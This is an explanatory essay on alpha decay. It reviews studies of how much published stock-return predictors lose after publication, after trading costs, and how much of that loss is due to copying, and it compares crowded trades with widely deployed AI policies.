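# Alpha decay as evidence on how learned policies degrade when widely copied

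## Trading strategies, learned policies and the effect of being copied

Alpha decay is the tendency of a profitable trading strategy to earn less after its discovery, especially once other investors know about it. Stock markets are good for studying this because researchers can often date a strategy's publication to the month and compare its returns before and after. Software that learns from data how to act may have the same problem. A developer trains one model and runs it for thousands or millions of people, who act on nearly the same advice. If the advice worked in testing partly because few people were following it, it may work less well once many do.

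### A small example

Suppose an investor thinks that cheap stocks will do better than expensive ones. A stock is cheap in this sense if the company's book value, the net worth in its accounts, is high compared with the market price of its shares. The investor ranks 100 companies by this book-to-market ratio, buys $100 of the cheapest twenty and sells short $100 of the most expensive twenty. To sell short is to borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, which makes money if the price has dropped. Economists call a measurable trait that has forecast stocks' later returns a *predictor*, or an *anomaly*. A *long-short portfolio* uses a predictor to buy the stocks expected to do better and short those expected to do worse.

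If the cheap stocks rise 1.5% over the next month and the expensive ones rise 0.9%, the investor makes $1.50 on the cheap stocks and loses 90 cents on the expensive ones, for a gain of 60 cents per $100, or 0.6%. Traders measure such amounts in *basis points*, hundredths of a percentage point, so this is a gain of 60 basis points. The investor shorts the expensive stocks so that the gain depends less on how the whole market moves. If the market had done five percentage points worse that month, both groups of stocks would have fallen, but the gain would have been about the same.

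Those figures are made up, but their size is realistic. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) built long-short portfolios for 97 published predictors, mostly by buying the fifth of stocks at one extreme and shorting the fifth at the other. Over the original studies' sample periods, the average portfolio earned 58.2 basis points a month. The Tuck School of Business' *Description of Fama/French Factors* sets out the standard version of the cheap-minus-expensive trade, which has a monthly record going back to July 1926. This version gives small and large companies equal weight on each side to keep the trade from becoming a bet on small companies.

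Some of the 60 basis points may be compensation for risk. If cheap stocks swing more with the market than expensive ones, the portfolio will profit on average because markets tend to rise. If that accounts for 10 of the 60, the other 50 are *alpha*, the return a strategy earns beyond what its exposure to known risks would explain.

Whether a return counts as alpha depends on which sources of return are already "known". In *Generative AI for Stock Selection*, Rasekhschaffe (2026) tested trading signals written by a language model, and counted as alpha only what remained after allowing for six sources of return: the market, company size, cheapness, profitability, corporate investment and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to go on winning). By that standard, the investor in the example would have almost no alpha, because "cheapness" is more or less the same trade. So a strategy can lose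 its alpha when economists add to the list, even if it earns as much as before.

A steady return of 60 basis points a month is also worth more than a volatile one with the same average. The *Sharpe ratio* captures this by dividing the average excess return (the return above a riskless interest rate) by its volatility, the standard deviation of returns. Short sales roughly fund a long-short portfolio's purchases, so analysts usually treat its whole return as excess. If the example's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, the monthly ratio is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.69. For comparison, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published strategies and got an average annual Sharpe ratio of 0.98 on the data the original researchers had used.

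### Why a known mispricing should shrink

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or nearly the same thing, where it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give the example of two futures contracts on German government bonds, assumed to be identical, priced at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt makes DM5,000 when the prices converge. These trades help the prices converge, because buying pushes the London price up and selling pushes the Frankfurt price down.

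The same pressure acts on cheap stocks, though less neatly, because nobody can be sure what a company is worth. If a share worth $10 trades at $9, the first buyer stands to gain 11%. But buying raises the price, an effect called *price impact*, and once people with the same idea have pushed the share up to $9.60, the next buyer can gain only 4%. McLean described a similar process to Fortune (2012), in which investors read an academic paper, trade on it, and so bring prices closer to what the companies are worth. According to Shleifer and Vishny, arbitrageurs keep their methods secret so that others cannot imitate them.

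Imitation gives the first buyers a one-off gain. The buyer who paid $9 is up almost 7% once the imitators have finished buying. The strategy's record may therefore look best just as its future returns are shrinking, and Penasse (2022), in *Understanding Alpha Decay*, warns that an analyst can mistake the one-off gain for evidence that the strategy will keep working.

Trading costs and the risk that the gap will widen before it closes are reasons to expect a mispricing to shrink without disappearing. If the Frankfurt contract first rises to DM250,000, the trader must add DM5,000 to an initial deposit of DM6,500 or close the position at a loss. Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money, and clients who see only the loss may withdraw it. The argument applies only to mispricing. If cheap stocks earn more because they are riskier, and investors want to be paid for that risk, publicizing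 the higher returns gives nobody a reason to trade differently.

### Two meanings of "alpha decay"

Traders often use "alpha decay" to mean that a single piece of information becomes less useful for predicting prices as it ages. A signal computed tonight is most useful for predicting tomorrow's prices, less useful for next week's, and soon of no use. Ma and Smith (2025), in *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs*, model this mathematically by assuming that each signal helps forecast prices for a fixed number of periods and is then useless. Rasekhschaffe measures the decay by delaying trades. One combined strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.65 when it traded one day after the signal, 0.95 after five days and 0.83 after ten.

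This kind of fading usually takes hours or days, but it can be much slower. In *Alpha Decay*, Di Mascio, Lines and Naik (2017) followed the purchases of professional fund managers. They found that a newly bought stock earned 36 basis points of alpha in its first month, gradually less in the following months, and none after a year.

Alpha decay can also mean the fall in a strategy's alpha over the years after it is found or becomes known, and the term has this meaning from here on. A strategy can act on signals that go stale within a week and still earn the same return year after year, because every week brings new signals. It decays in this second sense when even the new signals earn less than they used to. Penasse defines alpha decay more narrowly, as only the fall that happens *because* an anomaly has become widely known. That definition is awkward because it assumes a cause that researchers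 dispute.

### Policies and copies

A *policy* is a rule that turns observations into actions. The term comes from the mathematics of control, and Ma and Smith use it formally. The trader in their model sees the two latest signals and the current holding, then chooses whether to hold the asset or short it. A policy assigns one of these two actions to every possible situation. The best policy changes the holding only when the signals are strong enough to justify the cost of switching. "Each month, buy the cheapest fifth of assets and short the most expensive fifth" is also a policy, written by a person. A neural network that turns prices into orders is a learned policy, and so is a language model that answers customers' questions.

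A *copy* is any further user running the same policy, or one that acts nearly the same. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, a theoretical paper on AI-driven investing, point out that two funds with similar return forecasts get in each other's way however they place their orders, while funds with different forecasts can share order-placing software without doing so. When many investors hold or trade the same positions at the same time, it is usually called *crowding*.

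In Meng and Chen's model, each fund's forecast is the true signal plus two kinds of error, one common to every AI system and one private to the fund. A number between 0 and 1 sets the mix of errors. At 1, all the funds make identical mistakes, as they might if they had trained similar models on the same data, and at 0 their mistakes are unrelated. Even at 0, every forecast contains the same true signal, so funds with accurate models will tend to buy the same stocks without copying each other. Shared tools can add to this overlap. Tang (2025) argues in *AlphaAgent* that language models asked to invent trading signals rely too heavily on existing knowledge and produce similar ones.

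### What a test before release can measure

Investors usually test a strategy with a *backtest*, which applies the rule to past prices and adds up the profit it would have made. Careful researchers find a pattern in one set of data (*in-sample*) and test it on data they did not use to find it (*out-of-sample*). Rasekhschaffe, for instance, had the language model propose signals using data from 2015 to 2018 and reported results only for 2019 to 2024. This separation is imperfect because the model, GPT-4.1, came out in 2025, and its training data may have included information about the later years.

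Even a backtest with no errors may not show how a trading rule would perform if many investors copied it. Past prices formed when few or no investors were using the rule, and the simulated investor's purchases do not change those prices.

Analysts partly correct for this by estimating price impact. Rasekhschaffe assumes a $100 million fund and puts the impact at 8.4 basis points a trade, plus 4.0 for the gap between buying and selling prices. Together these costs cut the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 1.57 to 0.78. The estimated impact grows with the square root of the fund's position relative to normal trading in the stock, which implies that the strategy stops being profitable at around $500 million. The formula leaves out other funds' trades. If four more funds of the same size sent the same orders on the same days, the five would together trade like one $500 million fund. All five would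 be near the point of no profit, while each one's backtest still showed a healthy return.

Tests of AI systems before release can have the same gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 models. Researchers take users' real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Then they count how often it misbehaves. These conversations are far closer to real use than invented questions, but the earlier model helped to shape them, and no user reads the new replies or changes behaviour because of them.

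For one release, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues checked how much the change in conversations mattered by rerunning the test on conversations from that model's own users. The change explained less of the largest forecasting errors than flaws in the simulated setting did. This is mildly reassuring about misbehaviour in chat, where one person's answer rarely makes another's worse, but it is little evidence about cases where users compete for the same thing, as traders do. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies the general case of models whose deployment changes the data they receive.

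### Three reasons for a decline

When a strategy does worse after its discovery, the original pattern may have been partly luck. A researcher who tests 100 stock traits with no predictive power, and accepts any that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, should expect about five to look like predictors. These will fail on new data whether or not anyone has heard of them. Falck and colleagues look for warning signs of this, such as a signal that takes many steps to calculate, or a Sharpe ratio that varies widely when they drop a random tenth of the stocks.

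A strategy may also stop working because the world has changed for unrelated reasons. A pattern in stock returns can disappear after a new tax or accounting rule, or when a long boom in one kind of company ends. A model that forecasts electricity demand becomes less accurate when households start to buy heat pumps, even if only one utility is using it.

A trading strategy may also become less profitable because other people copied it. McLean and Pontiff try to distinguish copying from luck by timing. Lucky patterns should fade as soon as the original sample ends, while copying should mostly begin with publication, several years later on average. The distinction is imperfect because some traders read drafts before publication, and changes in the world can happen before or after it. Copying should also depend on how an idea spreads. Falck and colleagues think it is a much smaller worry for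 investors whose ideas are proprietary and leak out slowly than for those who trade on published research.

Of the three causes of decay (luck, a changing world and copying), only copying bears directly on widely copied AI systems. The other two would hurt a model with one user as much as a model with a million. The damage from copying grows with the number of users, and a developer will not find it by testing a single copy more carefully.

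The question is what the record of trading strategies can teach us about learned policies that many people run at once. Answering it requires measuring how far returns fall and how much of the fall is due to copying. It also requires understanding how copies reduce one another's returns, whether the loss is gradual or sudden, and which policies outside finance work in a similar way. A navigation app that sends every driver down the same side street resembles a crowded trade, but a program that reads X-rays does not, because one correct diagnosis takes nothing away from the next. Many other systems are much harder to classify.

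## How far returns fall after a strategy is published

Before trading costs, a typical published strategy for picking US stocks has earned roughly half as much after publication as it did in the data its discoverers studied. Trading costs take most or all of the rest. McLean and Pontiff made the best-known measurement, and other researchers have since repeated it with different strategies, different measures of success and newer data.

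### Three periods for each predictor

McLean and Pontiff searched peer-reviewed finance, accounting and economics journals for predictors. They kept 97, from 80 studies, that were statistically significant at the 5% level and that they could rebuild from public data. For most of these, they bought the fifth of stocks at one extreme and shorted the fifth at the other, as in the cheap-minus-expensive example. Sixteen predictors were yes-or-no traits, so one side of the portfolio held the companies with the trait and the other held the rest. They almost always put the same amount of money into each stock on a side, regardless of the company's size.

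Some of the rebuilt predictors were only approximate. For example, one original study used Moody's downgrades of companies' credit ratings, but McLean and Pontiff had to use Standard & Poor's. Twelve of the 97 rebuilt predictors gave only weak results even over the years the original studies covered.

They then split each predictor's history into three periods. The first is the original study's sample, which lasted 323 months on average, or about 27 years. The second runs from the end of that sample to the journal's cover date and averaged 56 months, during which the original researchers wrote up their results, circulated drafts and waited for referees. The third is everything after publication, an average of 156 months, with data ending in 2013.

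### The size of the fall

To compare the periods, McLean and Pontiff estimated this regression:

Rᵢₜ = aᵢ + β₁Sᵢₜ + β₂Pᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

R is the return of predictor i in month t. S equals 1 in the months between the end of the sample and publication, P equals 1 in the months after publication, and both are 0 otherwise. Each predictor has its own constant, a, so the regression compares every predictor with its own past, and e is the part of the return that the other terms don't explain. β₁ and β₂ are the average changes in monthly return, relative to the original sample, in the periods marked by S and P respectively.

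The average predictor in McLean and Pontiff's study earned 58.2 basis points a month in-sample. Compared with that, they estimated that returns were 15.0 basis points (26%) lower between the end of the sample and publication (β₁), and 33.7 basis points (58%) lower after publication (β₂). An investor with $100 long and $100 short in the average portfolio would have made 58 cents a month at first, then about 43 cents, then about 25 cents. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck in the original studies could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to publication.

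These estimates are imprecise. The standard error is 7.7 basis points for the fall before publication and 9.0 for the fall after it, which implies 95% ranges of zero to about 52% and roughly 28% to 88%. The estimates also changed as the study grew. In a January 2013 draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated falls of about 10% before publication and 35% after. Still, they could firmly reject both the possibility that returns do not fall after publication and the possibility that they vanish.

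McLean and Pontiff also give simple averages of 58.2, 40.2 and 26.4 basis points for the three periods. These imply falls of 31% and 55%, slightly different from the regression's 26% and 58%, because the two methods weight the predictors differently. The simple averages use each predictor's mean return in a period and count every predictor equally. The regression pools individual months, so predictors with long records after publication count for more. Suppose one predictor lost 10 basis points and has two years of data after publication, while another lost 40 and has twenty years. The average loss is 25 basis points if the two predictors count equally, but about 37 if every month counts equally.

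Returns to these strategies were also drifting down over the decades, perhaps because trading was getting cheaper, so the fall after publication might have been part of that drift. McLean and Pontiff checked this by subtracting the average return of all predictors in the same month from each predictor's return, which removes anything that affected every predictor at once. Returns still fell by 31.0 basis points, or 53%, after publication.

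Returns fell unevenly. In the first year after the original sample ended, they were about the same as before. They then ran more than 20 basis points below the in-sample average until two years after publication, and 41 and 43 basis points below it in the third and fourth years. The shortfall was about 20 basis points in the fifth year and averaged 34 after that. Estimates for single years are imprecise, so the apparent recovery in year five may be noise. A delay of a couple of years is plausible, though, because some investors read a paper long after it comes out, and the first imitators' purchases can hold a strategy's returns up for a while.

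### Which predictors fell most

Predictors with higher in-sample returns lost more. McLean and Pontiff estimated that a predictor lost 0.2 basis points plus 0.548 times its in-sample return. One that had earned 100 basis points a month would lose about 55, and one that had earned 30 would lose about 17. Because the constant is almost zero, strong and weak predictors lost nearly the same share of their returns, about 55%.

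Stronger predictors lost their returns sooner. By the same method, a predictor that had earned 100 basis points had already lost about 37 of them before publication, while one that had earned 30 had lost nothing. Luck would produce this pattern, since the highest returns in any collection tend to be the luckiest. Traders who read the drafts and used the most profitable ideas first would also produce it.

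A strategy is easier to carry out with liquid stocks, which investors can trade in large amounts at little cost, and with stocks that have low *idiosyncratic risk*, meaning price swings peculiar to one company, which a trader cannot offset by betting against the market or the industry. Predictors concentrated in such stocks earned less than other predictors after publication, but most of them had earned less before it too. Their lower returns after publication therefore do not by themselves show that returns fall further where a strategy is easier to carry out.

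McLean and Pontiff ranked all stocks from 0 to 1 on each trait and averaged the ranks of the stocks in each portfolio. A portfolio whose average rank for idiosyncratic risk was 0.1 higher than another's earned about 21 basis points more before publication and about 20 more afterwards, so returns fell by nearly the same amount in both. Of the five traits they tested, only the dollar value of trading had a statistically clear link to the size of the fall, with a rank 0.1 higher associated with an extra fall of about 11 basis points. This gives some support to the idea that investors put their money where they can trade most easily, but the support is weaker than the difference in later returns alone would suggest.

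How far returns fall may also depend on the kind of information a predictor uses. Predictors built only from prices and trading volumes, such as momentum, earned about 30 basis points more than the others before publication and lost most of that advantage afterwards. Returns on predictors that compare a company's accounts with its market price, such as book-to-market, fell by only about 12 basis points, compared with 31 for the rest. Both differences in the size of the fall could be due to chance.

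### Signs of extra trading

If investors acted on the published research, their trading should have raised volume as well as lowered returns. After adjusting for the general growth in trading over time, McLean and Pontiff found that trading volume in the stocks a predictor selects was about a fifth higher after publication than in the original sample, and the dollar value of trading was about a tenth higher. Volume had already risen by about half as much before publication, which is consistent with some investors seeing drafts early.

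Short selling is especially informative, because anyone using these strategies has to short particular stocks. *Short interest* is the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short. During the original sample periods, it was 0.14 percentage points higher for stocks on the short side of these strategies than for those on the buy side. After publication, the gap more than tripled to about 0.46 points. Short selling became much more common over these decades, and that alone could have widened the gap somewhat.

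The returns of published strategies also began to move together. McLean and Pontiff compared each strategy's monthly returns with the average returns of two groups, the other unpublished strategies and the other published ones. Before publication, a strategy gained about 0.75% when the unpublished group gained 1%, and its returns did not move with the published group's. After publication, it gained only 0.07% when the unpublished group gained 1%, but about 0.64% when the published group did. Publication doesn't change the companies whose stocks are traded, so the shift probably occurred because the same investors had started to trade all the published strategies, and their purchases and sales moved the returns together.

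### The fall in Sharpe ratios

Falck and colleagues repeated the measurement using Sharpe ratios instead of average returns. They hedged each of their 72 strategies against market movements and assumed that investors could not see a company's annual accounts until four months after its financial year ended. They then dropped the 12 strategies with in-sample Sharpe ratios below 0.3, because these had performed poorly even on the original data.

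Across the other 60 strategies, the Sharpe ratio after publication was 0.57 higher for each extra point of Sharpe ratio before it. A strategy with a ratio of 1.0 in the original sample would be expected to have a ratio of about 0.57 later, a fall of 43%. The median strategy kept 55% of its original ratio. These falls are somewhat smaller than McLean and Pontiff's 58%, but the two sets of strategies differ, and a Sharpe ratio falls by less than the return if volatility also drops.

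Strategies lost more of their in-sample Sharpe ratio the later they were published, with each year adding five percentage points to the loss. If strategies published in 1995 lost 20% of their original ratio, those published in 2005 would be expected to lose 70%. Publication year alone accounted for about 30% of the variation between strategies. In-sample ratios changed little over time, so newer strategies looked as good as older ones when published but did worse afterwards.

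This trend cannot continue for long, because a few more years of it would take the average loss past 100%. It may also reflect the period studied as much as the strategies themselves. The US data end in April 2014, so Falck and colleagues could follow a strategy published in 2008 for only six years, during which most such strategies did badly. They suspect that newer papers report more patterns that arose by chance, and they give less weight to faster copying as an explanation.

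Nearly all of this evidence is American, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, compared returns before and after publication for 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets. The United States was the only country where returns reliably fell after publication. They suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep markets separate, so a strategy can stop earning excess returns in the United States while the same mispricing persists abroad.

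### What is left after trading costs

All the returns so far are *gross*, meaning before trading costs. The most basic cost is the gap between buying and selling prices, called the *bid-ask spread*. Swapping one stock for another costs about one full spread, half on the sale and half on the purchase.

Chen and Velikov (2017), in *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo*, give a back-of-the-envelope sum for a typical published strategy. After publication it earns about 30 basis points a month before costs. Each month the investor has to replace about 15% of the stocks on each of the two sides, and the average spread on those stocks is about 100 basis points:

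30 − 2 × 0.15 × 100 = 0

With $100 on each side, the investor replaces $15 of stock on each, or $30 in all. At 1%, this costs 30 cents, which is the whole profit. Chen and Velikov did the full calculation for 120 anomalies and found an average of −3 basis points a month.

A spread of 1% is high for large companies in modern markets, but these strategies also buy many tiny companies whose shares few people trade, because they put equal money into every stock. In 2014 the most common spread was about 5 basis points, while the average spread these strategies paid was 67.

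Investors can reduce trading costs by putting more money into larger companies. They can also trade less often by buying a stock only when it is among the most attractive and keeping it until it has dropped well out of that group. Chen and Velikov chose the best mix of these methods for each anomaly using only the original sample. In that sample, this raised the average net return from 5 to 38 basis points a month. After publication, the average net return with the same methods was 4 to 13 basis points a month, depending on how the average is calculated.

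Chen and Velikov (2022), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, extended the calculation to 204 anomalies. In the original samples, the average return was 68 basis points a month before trading costs and 44 after them, even with careful trading. The average net of costs fell to 9 basis points after publication, and to 4 in the post-publication months after 2005. These figures leave out price impact and the fees for borrowing shares to sell short, which earlier studies put at 10 to 20 basis points a month.

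Choosing the best strategies did not help much. An anomaly stronger than 90% of the others had earned 127 basis points a month in-sample before costs, but Chen and Velikov estimate that an investor should now expect about 6 after costs. They also tried four ways of combining many anomalies into one portfolio. Three earned around 380 basis points a month before costs between 1985 and 2005, but the best earned about 20 after costs in the years since.

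Trading costs may explain why gross returns fall by about half and then stop. Investors have no reason to keep trading on a predictor once its gross return no longer covers the cost of trading, so the return should settle near that cost. In Chen and Velikov's calculation, both are 30 basis points. A strategy can therefore still look profitable before costs long after it has stopped being worth copying. However, the costs in these studies are for an ordinary investor who trades at the prices on offer, and a specialist who waits for better prices may still make money.

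### Evidence from newer data

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, looked at about 200 published anomalies and split the record at the end of 2005, after electronic trading had begun to spread. They also separated out the smallest companies by keeping only the largest stocks, roughly 3,000 of them, that together make up 90% of the market's value. The median anomaly earned the following, in basis points a month before costs:

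| | All stocks | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

The fall from 48 to 19 is 60%, close to McLean and Pontiff's estimate, although here the data are split at a single date rather than at each anomaly's publication. The right-hand column is closer to what most professional investors could have earned, because they cannot put much money into tiny companies. Adjusting for the portfolios' exposure to the market raises the last figure only from 7 to 9.

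Even the winners since 2006 may have been lucky. Chen and Welch divided each anomaly's average return by its standard error to get its *t-statistic*. If every true return were zero, chance alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1. For the larger stocks the actual variance was 1.09, so luck could account for about 92% of the spread between good and bad anomalies. The best anomaly, which buys companies with high cash profits relative to their size, earned 66 basis points a month. After correcting for luck, Chen and Welch put its expected return at 6 basis points, or 13 if they assume that the typical anomaly still has a small positive return. The median strategy that buys cheap stocks and shorts expensive ones lost 4 basis points a month.

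Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, are a little more positive about what survives before costs. Using 177 anomalies and data to 2023, they found that the average alpha was much smaller after publication but still clearly above zero. This alpha is hard to collect because an investor who already owns the whole market has to decide how much money to move into the new strategy, and the best amount depends on future returns. When the researchers set the amount using only data from before publication, the average benefit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors who combined many anomalies and bet cautiously on each could still do better than the market in these tests, which ignore trading costs.

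Part of the missing return may have moved to an earlier date. In *Publication Effect*, Ivković and Zekhnini (2026) followed 34 of McLean and Pontiff's accounting predictors from 1994 to 2022, using the exact day each company's figures became public. Before a predictor's publication, prices reacted a little to the new figures and then drifted in the predicted direction for a long time. After publication, most of the price change came within a few days, and the later drift was much smaller. The reaction did not speed up for every predictor, and for some it reversed. It became stronger mainly for predictors that forecast companies' later earnings.

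Researchers who test these strategies usually wait several months before trading, to be sure that investors could have seen the accounts. If a company reports on March 9, the simulated investor buys at the end of June. That delay once reduced returns only slightly, because the price was still adjusting in June. Now most of the adjustment is over by the middle of March, so an investor who follows the published strategy buys too late to profit from it.

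## How much of the fall is due to copying

McLean and Pontiff estimate the effect of publication by subtracting the 26% fall that occurred before publication from the 58% fall measured after it. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points, or 55% of the whole fall, to investors who learned about the predictor from the published paper.

If some traders were already using early drafts, part of the 26% was also due to copying, and 32 points understates the effect of copying. The figure could also be too high, because the subtraction counts every later change as an effect of publication. The midpoint of the average post-publication period was 134 months after the sample ended, while the midpoint of the period between the end of the sample and publication was only 28 months after. The subtraction therefore compares returns from dates almost nine years apart, and trading became much cheaper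 over these decades.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 32 points come from an 18.7 basis point difference between two falls, one of 33.7 basis points (standard error 9.0) and one of 15.0 (standard error 7.7). If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 12 and a 95% range from slightly below zero to 42 basis points. The true range is probably narrower, because both falls are measured from the same starting point. Even so, publication could have caused very little of the fall or most of it.

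Publication is also only one way a strategy can spread. Traders can find a pattern themselves, hire someone who knows it, or buy a fund that uses it. Even if a study showed that publication had no effect on returns, the effect of copying would still be unknown.

### Why copying can make a record look better

Penasse points out that prices move in a strategy's favour while its alpha is falling. Suppose a long-short portfolio earns 0.6% a month and its average stock will stay mispriced for another 20 months. The stocks are then mispriced by about 12%. If imitators reduce the return to 0.3% a month over the same 20 months, the remaining mispricing is only 20 × 0.3 = 6%. Prices correct the other 6% as the return falls, which gives anyone already holding the portfolio a gain equal to ten months of the old return.

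The effect on the measured fall depends on when prices jump. If they jump in the last month of a ten-year sample, the sample's average return is (119 × 0.6 + 6)/120, or about 0.645% a month. The researcher reports 64.5 basis points instead of 60, and the later fall looks like 53% instead of 50%.

If the jump comes just after the sample ends, the average return over the next 56 months is (6 + 55 × 0.3)/56, or 40.2 basis points. The average has dropped by only a third even though alpha has halved. By coincidence, McLean and Pontiff's simple average for the months between the sample's end and publication is also 40.2. Traders who had halved the alpha before publication could therefore have produced the modest fall that McLean and Pontiff treat as mostly luck.

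### Predictors that nobody published

Another way to isolate the effect of publication is to compare published predictors with similar unpublished ones. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) mechanically combined about 240 items from companies' accounts, such as inventories and debt, into 29,000 ratios. For each of about 200 published predictors, they kept every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 over the same sample period, which left roughly 6,000 mined predictors per published one. They then scaled all the portfolios to earn 100 basis points a month in-sample and tracked their returns afterwards.

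The published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones kept 51%. If publication had lowered returns by 32 points and everything else had affected both groups equally, the mined predictors should have kept about 32 points more than the published ones. Returns also followed nearly the same path in both groups, declining for about five years after the sample ended and then staying flat for about five more.

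The paper has gone through several revisions. Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a trader's commentary on the December 2025 version, puts the shares at 56% for published predictors and 50% to 51% for mined ones. Adjusted for the portfolios' market exposure, the shares are 60% and 52%. The published predictors are further ahead in these figures, but the difference could still be due to chance.

However, the mined predictors may have been luckier to begin with. They might have lost 49 points to luck alone, while the published ones lost 15 to luck and 32 to publication. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping only mined predictors with t-statistics within 10%, and returns within 30%, of the published predictor's, and they found similar results.

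Matching t-statistics cannot settle how much of the fall is due to copying, because the share of a t-statistic that is due to luck can vary widely between portfolios. Chen and colleagues also built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying companies whose symbols start with A and shorting those that start with B. Some of these passed the same test in-sample, but afterwards they earned about nothing on average because their earlier returns were due only to luck.

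Strategies based on accounting ratios kept much more of their returns. For each June, Chen and colleagues sorted 29,000 of them by average return over the previous 30 years and measured their returns over the next year. The lowest fifth had lost 59 basis points a month, which an investor could have earned by buying the stocks these strategies shorted and shorting the ones they bought. The next year they lost 49 basis points a month, so that reversed trade would have earned only 17% less than before. The return of the highest fifth fell by 27%.

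These portfolios put equal money into each stock, as is standard in most published studies. In versions that put more money into larger companies, 57% to 60% of the return disappeared, but the statistical evidence for those returns was much weaker to begin with. Luck seems to explain much less than half of the return for strategies with records as strong as a typical published predictor's.

The timing of the fall supports this. Chen and colleagues looked for the 20 strongest accounting patterns in data from 1963 to 1980, a period when researchers had published only a few predictors. The patterns' returns did not fall on average between 1981 and 2004, then dropped to about 40% of the original level. Strategies based on changes in inventories, for example, earned 1.22 times their original return from 1981 to 2004, but only 0.22 times it from 2005 to 2023. If the patterns had been mostly luck,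 they would have failed in 1981.

These patterns weakened long after they could first have been discovered. Copying is a plausible cause, since researchers published papers on several of the same themes in the 1990s and early 2000s. A broader change in markets after 2004 could also explain the timing.

The best defence of the copying explanation is that traders could have found the mined predictors without help from a journal. The ratios are simple, and Varma notes that the idea of using company accounts to forecast returns goes back at least to Graham and Dodd's *Security Analysis* of 1934. A paper on inventory growth may also lead investors to trade on dozens of similar ratios. Chen and colleagues reduced the second problem by dropping mined predictors whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with those of the published predictor, which hardly changed the results, but they could not remove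 ratios that hedge funds had found for themselves.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that publishing a pattern in a journal makes little difference by itself. It is much weaker evidence about copying, because nobody knows how much money was invested in the unpublished patterns.

### Returns that were supposed to last

Copying should reduce returns that come from mispricing but not those that compensate investors for risk. To test this, Chen and colleagues read the papers behind 173 predictors and recorded the explanation given for each. They classified 105 predictors as mispricing and 34 as risk, and found no clear position in the papers on the other 34.

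The risk-based predictors lost 66% of their return after the original sample, compared with 43% for the rest. The 23-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so it may be due to chance, but the risk-based predictors clearly did not hold up better. One of them, based on an elaborate model of why companies that own a lot of real estate should be riskier, earned 8 basis points a month between 2005 and 2023.

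Chen and colleagues conclude that journals often mistake mispricing for risk. If so, investors could have copied the strategies labeled as risk-based like any others. But a cause unrelated to mispricing, such as luck, would also have lowered both kinds of return. The test would have been good evidence for copying if the risk-based returns had survived. Because they fell too, the result fits either explanation.

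### Publication or cheaper trading

US markets changed a lot while these papers were coming out. In 2001, exchanges began quoting share prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Fast internet connections became common soon afterwards. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong argued in 2014 that changes like these had weakened predictors in general.

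Chen and colleagues compared three ways of dating the fall. The table gives the average monthly return of published predictors, in basis points, before and after each date.

| Where the record is split | Average date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original sample | February 2000 | 72 | 37 |
| Spread of fast internet | December 2004 | 71 | 31 |
| Date that best fits each predictor | March 2001 | 80 | 25 |

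All three fit about equally well. Looking at individual predictors does not help much, because their returns are noisy. A typical predictor's monthly return has a standard deviation of 350 basis points, so its five-year average has a standard error of 350/√60, or about 45 basis points, which is about as large as the falls in the table.

Pooling the predictors gives a more precise but still imprecise answer. Excluding predictors based on risk, Chen and colleagues estimate that returns fell by 31% of their original level when the sample ended and by another 15% of that level after publication. Publication would then account for about a third of the fall, compared with 55% in McLean and Pontiff's subtraction. The standard error on the 15% is 12 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

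The estimates change greatly if the regression also allows for a general fall after 2004. That fall is 57% of the original return, while the end of the sample accounts for only 3%. Taken literally, this would mean that neither luck nor publication mattered much, and that returns on nearly all predictors fell at around the same time for some other reason.

There are good reasons not to take this result literally. If these predictors took as long to be published as McLean and Pontiff's did, the average one was published in October 2004, 56 months after February 2000. The supposed effect of the internet therefore starts within about two months of the average publication date. Publication dates vary between predictors, so the regression can partly separate the two, but the 3% has a standard error of 13 points. McLean and Pontiff's estimate of a 53% fall, after removing whatever affected all predictors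 in the same month, is also evidence against this result.

Cheaper trading reduces a predictor's return only if somebody trades on it, so it doesn't really compete with copying as an explanation. If a strategy earns 60 basis points before costs and costs 60 to run, nobody has a reason to copy it. When the cost drops to 30, imitators can profit until their trading pushes the return before costs down to 30. This fall would appear in the data as an effect of the date, even though copying caused it.

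A market-wide change can also reduce returns without copying. For example, prices may have been wrong because ordinary investors overpaid for exciting companies. If better information led them to stop, the mispricing would shrink without any arbitrageur trading on it.

### Evidence from other countries

Jacobs and Müller found that returns reliably fell after publication only in the United States. Copying could explain this, since US stocks are cheap to trade and many professional investors watch them, but so could luck. Researchers usually discover anomalies in US data, so they select the ones that happened to do well there. Returns in other countries played no part in that selection, so it gives no reason to expect them to fall afterward.

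The finding is more of a problem for explanations based on technology. Fast internet spread through many countries at about the same time, so if it had weakened predictors directly, returns should have fallen in those countries too. A technological explanation could still be right if the important change was in US trading costs, or if the internet lowered returns mainly by making US strategies easier to copy.

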